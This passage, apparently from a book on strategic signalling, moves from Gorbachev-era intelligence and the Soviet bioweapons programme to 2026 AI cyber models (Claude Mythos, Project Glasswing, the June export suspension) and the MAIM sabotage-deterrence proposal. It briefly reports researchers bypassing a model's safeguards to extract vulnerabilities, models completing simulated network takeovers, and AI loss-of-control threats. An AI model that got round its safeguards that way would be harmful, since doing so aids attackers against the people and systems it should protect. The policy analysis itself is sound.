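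American intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Gorbachev's aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan. Before then, they described his diplomacy as a way to gain time for economic recovery and slow American rearmament. They judged Soviet intentions mainly by military strength, which they could count, and they saw no reduction in it until late 1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned in an estimate that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation.

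After President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, Gorbachev again had to persuade an American administration that his intentions were defensive. Some of Bush's officials suspected him of scheming to divide the United States from West Germany and other allies, according to a page on a National Intelligence Council memorandum about the withdrawals.

Relying on personal impressions served Reagan well, but it is risky. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938 and decided that he "could be relied upon when he had given his word". The intelligence agencies' caution would have been more useful against Hitler. In the 1980s, the agencies were too cautious, partly because they overestimated Soviet strategic forces.

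### Experiments on how people read signals

Weinberger's reaction was not unusual. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most reassuring to people who already needed the least reassurance, so opinion became more divided. In Kydd's model, a costly signal should instead bring opinions closer together, because everyone interprets it the same way.

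People also seem to weigh threats more heavily than concessions. In an experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials think the same way, a 10% cut like Gorbachev's would do little by itself to reassure them.

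A government that has made a painful sacrifice can easily overestimate how much it has impressed its rival. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) studied senders and receivers of signals separately in an experiment and found gaps between them.

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) asked whether a promise of peace can constrain a government. He gave 1,515 American adults a hypothetical scenario in which China or Japan built up its military. Breaking an earlier commitment to peace damaged the country's credibility. This gives governments some reason to keep such promises, though a government that expects to win a war may not care much about its reputation.

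The people in these survey experiments reacted to short scenarios or a single deal, whereas American officials watched Gorbachev for years and could ask him for further proof. In 1987, Reagan began naming steps that would persuade him, such as a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The experiments help explain why single gestures so often failed, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of a long series of gestures.

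### Whether economic decline explains it

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2001 that Gorbachev retreated mainly because the Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20% of national output, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer.

If economic trouble pushed Gorbachev into making concessions, they were weaker evidence of his intentions than they seemed, because an aggressive leader might have had to make them too. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that the Soviet Union is defensive. If a defensive state would make deep cuts with probability 0.6 and an aggressive one with probability 0.1, seeing the cuts raises the official's estimate to 86%. If economic trouble raises those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4,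 the estimate rises only to 67%. American intelligence analysts reasoned much like this when they called Gorbachev's policy a tactic.

Economic decline explains why the Soviet Union had to cut military spending, but it doesn't explain as well how it did so. A poor but aggressive state could have cut its air defences or support troops and kept its forward tank divisions. The Soviet Union had no financial reason to let Americans live outside a missile factory, and the INF Treaty saved little money. The officials who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 faced an even worse economy, yet they wanted to hold the Soviet Union together by force. Forsberg (1999) likewise argues in *Power, interests and trust* that trust grew in ways that changes in power cannot fully explain. Economic pressure probably made some retreat likely, while Gorbachev's views did more to determine which forces he cut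 and how openly.

### The secret biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspection. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical organisation. Some estimates put the programme's workforce as high as 65,000 and its capacity for producing smallpox at 90 to 100 tons a year.

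The cover worked because biological research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. Vaccine researchers need live pathogens, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine or a pesticide can also grow anthrax. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was in the tanks. Some factories were meant to start making weapons only if war approached, so they had no large stockpile to find. An SS-20, by contrast, had no civilian use, and the inspectors at Votkinsk knew what to look for.

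In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence of the wider biological weapons programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

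The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's information with Gorbachev privately, partly because a public scandal might have weakened him and endangered other arms talks. A senior Soviet official sent Gorbachev a written account of the programme in May 1990, though historians disagree about how much Gorbachev already knew. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied any weapons work.

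Gorbachev's other concessions were real despite the programme, since the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles and withdraw the tanks. But Americans could learn nothing about Soviet laboratories from these concessions, and anyone who treated them as proof of general good faith was mistaken.

Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another inspect their non-military biological sites and, once they had settled the rules, their military ones. The visits caused disputes and settled little. Western inspectors found factories in Russia that seemed far too large or too heavily protected for civilian work, but they could not prove how anyone now intended to use them. Russian inspectors asked to see plants belonging to Pfizer, an American drug company, and American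 firms feared for their trade secrets. Some of the Russian officials carrying out the agreement had helped to run the old programme.

The visits stopped in 1994. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, so Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia's official position later became that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

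## Claude Mythos and a cyber-defence programme that alarmed Beijing, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to a group of organisations, led by large American companies, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It called this effort Project Glasswing. Chinese officials feared that the United States could use the same model to attack China, and a large Chinese security company soon announced its own systems for attack and defence.

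### Why cyber defence looks like offence

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as crash a computer or take control of it. An exploit is a way of taking advantage of that mistake. Defenders and attackers both start by searching code for vulnerabilities, and both often go on to build a working exploit, because that is the surest way to prove that a suspected flaw is dangerous. Their actions differ only after that, when the defender tells the software's maker and the attacker keeps the flaw secret. A government that learns its rival has an excellent tool for finding flaws therefore learns little about what the rival will do with it. The Soviet tanks that could grow either vaccines or anthrax posed the same problem, but they were easier to check because inspectors could visit the buildings that held them.

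The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that breaking into a rival's network can be defensive. A state that wants the option to attack in a crisis has to break in beforehand, since a serious operation can take months to prepare. But a state that only wants to protect itself also benefits from breaking in, because it can see what tools the rival's hackers are building and whom they plan to target. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency doing this to Chinese military hackers. A state that discovers an intruder usually cannot tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or only defending itself, and access used to copy files may later be used to delete them. Buchanan concluded that the state will tend to assume the worst and respond with intrusions of its own.

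His argument explains mutual hacking better than it explains war. The United States and China have broken into each other's networks for decades without going to war over it, which suggests that governments treat most intrusions as ordinary spying.

Project Glasswing was less provocative than the intrusions Buchanan described because its partners searched their own software and the shared software they relied on. Still, fixing flaws can weaken a rival. Intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret to use later, and each one a partner fixes is one fewer for Chinese hackers. If American companies fixed their systems while Chinese systems stayed exposed, the United States would also have less to fear from retaliatory cyberattacks, much like a country with a missile shield. The comparison is imperfect because a fix to shared software protects anyone who installs it, including people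 in China.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free software that runs most of the world's servers. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

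Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but it lets anyone confirm later that the document has not changed. Anthropic could therefore keep a flaw secret from attackers and later prove that it had known about it. This made its claims easier to check, but it could not show that Anthropic had disclosed every flaw it knew of.

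Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the fullest collection of results in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations were at 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite human researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

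Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools, and he had less reason than a launch partner to flatter Anthropic. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

OpenAI ran a comparable programme called Daybreak. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it would use Daybreak to widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards, while the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests. Because two competing developers chose to give trusted defenders more access than they gave the public, Anthropic's hostility to the Chinese government is less likely to have been the main reason for the policy.

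### Whether Mythos was a leap

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The April figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the later ones from AISI and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

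| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, April test | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Finished 3 of 10 runs | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, May results | Finished 6 of 10 runs | Finished 3 of 10 runs |

Epoch's account suggests that the improvement between April and May reflects a change in the version tested rather than a month of rapid progress. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then the stronger one that Glasswing partners had been using since 7 April. The ranges were also easier than real targets because they had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

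Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

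Epoch's Capabilities Index, which covers many kinds of task, shows no comparable jump. According to Epoch's data from September 2026, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. That is about 16 points a year, against a trend of 14 or 15, so AI in general was improving at roughly its usual pace while one dangerous skill was several months ahead.

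Steady progress can still look like a leap when a task has many steps. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of succeeding at each:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

As the model's success rate at each step rises by a few percentage points at a time, the share of attacks it finishes stays near zero and then climbs quickly. In this calculation, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the share of finished runs from three in ten to six in ten. Real steps are not equally hard. If they were, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would have finished about one run in five, yet no model before Mythos Preview had finished any.

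How quickly defenders install fixes sets another threshold. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed it. If companies take 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 60 days to build an exploit, the companies are safe. They are still safe if the attackers' time falls to 40 days, but if it falls to 20, every company is open to attack for ten days. For this reason, Epoch expected wide access to Mythos-level models to require much faster patching.

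The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI could handle was doubling every eight months. By February, AISI had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. It remained unclear whether their results reflected a faster trend or a single jump.

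There is little sign yet that Mythos was a technological leap on the scale of Dreadnought. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that vulnerability reports had reached record levels since June without a proportionate rise in attacks. But this may be partly because Anthropic kept the model from most potential attackers.

### How far behind China was

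In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

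Exploit development may be an exception. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

These results give a rough estimate of how long Glasswing's partners had to prepare. If Chinese open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the best closed models, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and Chinese models kept to the trend, they would need 11 to 14 months, until the spring or early summer of 2027. Kimi K3's weak results on exploits make the longer estimate more plausible for that skill.

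### Chinese reactions

The best account of official opinion is The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that relies on unnamed sources. According to the report, officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions on American developers, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but did not plan to act immediately. They also wanted to keep relations warm before President Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States, which gave them a reason to keep their public complaints mild.

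In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that endangered China's critical infrastructure. As Martin points out, he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not mention China's own hacking. Cyberattack was one of six AI risks on his list, and the first was the threat to China's political system, including from people who use AI to spread rumours. An intelligence chief has a professional interest in describing foreign threats, but Chen's warning closely resembled one issued in June by the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which said that AI could reshape cyber operations within months.

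Chinese commentators were more divided. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated several responses from April. An article in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous Chinese security researcher also thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first. Founder Park, a subsidiary of GeekPark, suspected a commercial motive and imagined Anthropic warning the world about hackers, then charging "protection money" to companies that shared its values.

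China-based analysts at the market research firm IDC made the most detailed complaint. They argued that Glasswing's partners would learn about flaws early and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to search for the same flaws themselves and stay exposed for longer. This is partly right. Chinese users can install a fix for an open-source program once its maker publishes it, but they may not hear about the flaw until then. Glasswing also offered no similar help to the makers of Chinese software, which Beijing has been encouraging its agencies to use in place of foreign products.

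### 360's sword and shield

360 Security Technology, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, gave the most direct corporate response. At a conference in Beijing, it announced Yitian Tulong, a pair of systems named after two legendary weapons in a martial arts novel. Tulongfeng searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen defends networks and responds to attacks. According to The Wire (2026), the argument at the launch was that Mythos would create "one way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems but China could not probe theirs.

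Pairing the systems made sense for a defender, since 360 has to find the security flaws in its customers' networks to fix them. An American official could read the announcement differently, because 360 had complained about foreigners probing Chinese systems and then presented a tool that could probe foreign ones. The US government already distrusted 360 and had put it on a trade blacklist in 2020.

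The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because confirmation takes time, but nobody outside China had verified either number. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, admitted Chinese AI models were 20 to 30% less capable than American ones. He argued that 360 could make up the difference by combining several models with its security experts, tools and database of known flaws.

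His argument is reasonable, since good tools can get much more out of a weak model, but it is untested. The British and American tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 measured general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about 360's combined system. Both Anthropic and 360 had an interest in making their products sound formidable. AISI had independently tested Mythos Preview, but an American planner had only 360's own claims about what Tulongfeng could do. During the missile gap, a similar lack of evidence allowed Soviet boasts to influence American forecasts.

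### The American suspension of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either one. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

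The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order withheld very little capability from Chinese hackers.

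| 2026 | |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over when its other American and international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back.

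The suspension did not target China in particular. It also shut out British and Japanese users, and Chinese companies lost no authorised access, because Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled firms in 2025. However, Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* links Washington's closer scrutiny of AI releases to fears that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could misuse the models.

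The order nevertheless gave Beijing a better reason to worry, because it showed that the US government could take control of access to a commercial model within hours. Until June, Chinese officials could regard the restrictions as the policy of a private company whose chief executive disliked their government. The order created a commitment problem, since even if Anthropic sincerely wanted its models to serve defence, it could not promise how a future American government would use its power over them. According to The Wire's guest commentary on 360's launch, which came after the order, China wanted an equivalent partly because Washington had decided to treat Mythos as a strategic asset. A guest commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought, however.

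Lifting the controls did not remove this worry, because the terms could prevent misuse but also brought American security agencies closer to a tool that China feared. In return for the lifting, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity. It also offered government agencies earlier access to powerful models and promised to take part in a new government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the process would strengthen American leadership in AI.

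Other evidence suggests that Glasswing was not preparation for a cyberattack on China. The Trump administration had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology after the company insisted on safeguards for military use, and Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. A government that saw Glasswing as preparation for an attack would have been foolish to fall out with the company that ran it. Chinese planners could reply that the US government could still use the model once the dispute ended.

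### Whether restricted access signalled hostility

The case for restricting access is strong whatever one thinks of China. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers could have started using it that day, while defenders would have needed weeks or months to fix the flaws it found. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that an Anthropic draft leaked before the launch warned that such models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

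China's own commentators and officials accept much of this reasoning. In the summer of 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that access to future AI models should depend on how dangerous they were. Beijing therefore objected mainly to its own exclusion. To defend that exclusion, Anthropic could cite a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Western researchers have found that the ministry shares these reports with the state security apparatus. Even if a Chinese bank used Mythos only to protect itself, Anthropic could not be sure that the flaws it found would stay with the bank's engineers.

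The case that Glasswing signalled hostility depends more on what Anthropic and the government said and did around it. When it announced the project, Anthropic argued that models like Mythos were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat among authoritarian governments. A Chinese official who read these statements next to the list of American launch partners could reasonably conclude that the aim was lasting superiority and that safety was a convenient justification. But Anthropic had held these views before it built Mythos, and it withheld Mythos Preview from the American public too.

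Telling Chinese software makers about flaws in their products would be better evidence of defensive intent than any statement. They could fix the flaws without China getting the model, and an aggressive state would lose an advantage by disclosing them, since it would prefer to keep them for its own hackers. But attackers can exploit a flaw until it is fixed, and the 48-hour rule might let Chinese intelligence learn of it before then. Anthropic could limit the damage by starting with flaws in Chinese software that few people outside China use.

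The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities its agencies discover or keep them for spying. If agencies that conduct cyberattacks can draw on the new clearinghouse before software makers have fixed the flaws, Beijing's fear is justified. A published rule against this would help a little, and it would help more if outside auditors could check compliance.

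How long the restrictions last may be the easiest thing to observe. A developer that only wants to give defenders a head start should relax its limits as similar tools spread. Anthropic moved in this direction on 6 October 2026, when it opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to more security professionals through three tiers of access. But it would also have done this if it simply wanted more customers, and wider access for approved users does not settle whether Chinese users will be allowed in. Once China has open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview, excluding Chinese defenders will no longer keep that capability from Chinese attackers. Anthropic would then need a different reason to keep excluding those defenders, such as its complaint that Chinese developers have copied Claude by training their own models on its answers.

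## The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

Claude Mythos alarmed Beijing by threatening China's position in one field, cybersecurity. The shift in power would be much larger if a country built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would sabotage each other's projects to prevent a rival from building superintelligence alone. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and urged governments to make it more stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers, when the paper came out.

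### How the threat would work

A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival may use the AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. A rival that expects this response has less reason to pursue superintelligence, because it would probably waste its investment.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of possible responses. It starts with spying on the rival's projects and moves on to covert sabotage of model training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on data centres. The last step is to threaten things the rival values outside AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the proposal treats physical attack as a last resort.

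The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens a preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that a state could deter its rival even if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. The Iranian case shows that states carry out such attacks, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

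Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would be more stable under these conditions:

- Each side can see roughly how far the other has got, through spying at first and later through agreed inspections.
- Each side knows what the other would do at each step of the ladder, so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.
- Companies build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
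- Inspectors can tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that merely serves customers.
- Neither side fortifies its AI projects against the other.

The last condition deliberately keeps both sides vulnerable, as the ABM Treaty did. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last some years, until governments can replace it with an agreement they can verify.

### Whether an AI lead could be decisive

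A state has little reason to risk war over a rival's AI project unless the project could give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could, because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might find a way to destroy its enemies' nuclear forces or block their missiles. They worry more about how quickly such a state could produce new weapons than about any one weapon.

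The argument for sabotage depends on an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Suppose one country is six months ahead when it fully automates its research, and automation makes research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. If automation only doubles the speed, the leader will have made one year's worth. A lead of a few months could therefore be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast fully automated research goes, which nobody has yet seen.

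In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a co-author object that an early lead may not be decisive. They point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. A rival could also steal the leader's models, and some of the rival's nuclear weapons might survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become overwhelming if AI recursively improves AI. That answers the point about months, but theft could still close the gap.

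James Fearon, who developed the commitment problem as an explanation of war, doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument as being that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures a nuclear state could take. Simple arithmetic supports this view, since an attacker that destroys 99% of a force of 600 warheads still leaves six, and it can't rehearse the attack. Good ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons. If building a new missile defence takes three years, a six-month lead in research may not be enough, unless AI speeds up production too.

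In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that there will be a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategy, for example, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. If he is right, no single moment will justify a preventive attack. But his forecast is no easier to prove than the forecast of recursive self-improvement, and he says that leaders who believe in a sudden leap might act on that belief anyway.

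### Which protective measures would alarm a rival

AI developers have good reasons to protect themselves that are unrelated to superpower rivalry. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep weights away from terrorists, but they warn that security good enough to stop a rival superpower would raise the risk of escalation, because the rival could no longer count on keeping up through theft or quietly stopping a project.

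The table compares common protective measures by what a foreign government could learn from them.

| Measure | Ordinary reason for it | Effect on a would-be saboteur | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting weights and limiting access | Preventing theft | Makes spying and covert tampering harder | Almost nothing |
| Vetting staff | Preventing theft and fraud | Makes it harder to recruit insiders | Very little |
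| Fences and guards | Keeping out criminals and terrorists | No protection against missiles | Nearly everything |
| Building in remote places | Cheap land and power | Fewer bystanders at risk | The location |
| Spreading computing across many sites | Limited local power, protection from outages | More targets to attack | The buildings, but not which ones work together |
| Burying data centres | Very few commercial reasons | Protects against many physical attacks | The digging, but not what happens inside |
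| Installing air defences | Protection in a wider war | Protects against some physical attacks | Most of the equipment |

A rival could easily tell a fence from a bunker, but it would struggle to tell security against criminals from security against its own spies, because both rely on the same locks, software and background checks. A developer that improves its cybersecurity for commercial reasons may also unintentionally prevent covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

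Burying a large data centre would be the clearest warning sign. It would add years to construction and multiply the cost, and few customers would pay for it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its AI projects while rejecting inspections and negotiations will give its rivals ample confirmation of belligerent intentions.

A state that fears sabotage may bury its data centres even if it has no plans for dominance. Suppose a rival thinks it 60% likely that a state has no such plans. If 50% of peaceful states would bury their data centres, compared with 70% of states that seek dominance, seeing the state do so lowers the rival's estimate only to 52%. Threats of sabotage make burial even less informative, because they give peaceful states a stronger reason to do it. Refusing inspection is better evidence of plans for dominance, since a peaceful state could bury its data centres and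 still let inspectors in. But a peaceful state might also refuse, because it could reasonably fear that inspectors would learn where to strike.

### AI developers as military targets

MAIM would make private companies possible targets of foreign armed forces. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but it cannot retaliate against a state or negotiate a treaty with one. It would have to rely on its government for protection, and the government would probably want more control over the company's research in return.

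Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs a country's targeting software might qualify in wartime. An attack on one that was training a general-purpose model in peacetime would be much harder to justify, because any military benefit would still be in the future. The same buildings may serve hospitals and banks, so an attack could harm people with no connection to the project.

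Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They concede that most people do not yet see it that way but expect norms to change as the stakes become clearer. They treat full automation of AI research as the line a state should not cross, and they note that most leading AI companies plan to automate this research. Under their proposal, a chief executive who tells investors that full automation is near could therefore make the company a target, because foreign planners may conclude that it is about to cross the line.

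Remote data centres have a similar drawback. An attack on them would kill fewer people, so a government may be more willing to order one.

### Red lines, visibility and recovery

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*. The deterring state has to make clear which action would trigger a response, and it has to threaten harm that its rival believes it would inflict. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet these conditions.

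Hendrycks and Khoja offer recursion as the red line and say that a red line can work even if it is vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is weaker than it seems because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI systems could go from doing half of a company's research to nearly all of it over a few years without any comparable event to mark the change.

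David Abecassis of MIRI also warns that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier threshold. An earlier threshold would give more warning but include more harmless projects.

Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. For example, an intelligence agency might watch 20 projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the real one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, it would give 0.9 correct warnings and 1.9 false ones on average,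 so only about a third of its warnings would be right.

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve it. This is true, but MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous. American officials who overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s responded by building more of their own, whereas under a policy of preventive sabotage the same mistake could lead to an attack.

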